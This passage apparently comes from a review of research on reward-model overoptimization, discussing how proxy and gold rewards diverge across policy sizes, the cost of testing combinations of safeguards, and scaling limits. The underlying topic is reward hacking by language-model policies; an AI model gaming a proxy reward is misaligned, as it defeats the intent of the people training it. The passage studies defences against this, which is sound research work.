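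Gao and colleagues used no noise in their main experiments. They point out that their set-up also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Small models

The joint tests used small models by current standards, though Gao and colleagues found some evidence that this matters little. When they compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Wolf and colleagues cited this result to justify using a policy of 410 million parameters. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one might appear if more sizes were tested. Size did matter in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs.

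At that small scale, it would be feasible to test every combination of six safeguards. Wolf's team needed about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for four rounds with one seed, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. If each run took as long, 64 combinations with eight seeds each would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or less than three weeks on 64 chips. People would still have to compare checkpoints and read the replies for broken text.

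Experiments become much more expensive as models grow, and the largest experiments have tested the fewest combinations of safeguards. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who studied models with up to 405 billion parameters, kept the same safeguards in place throughout.
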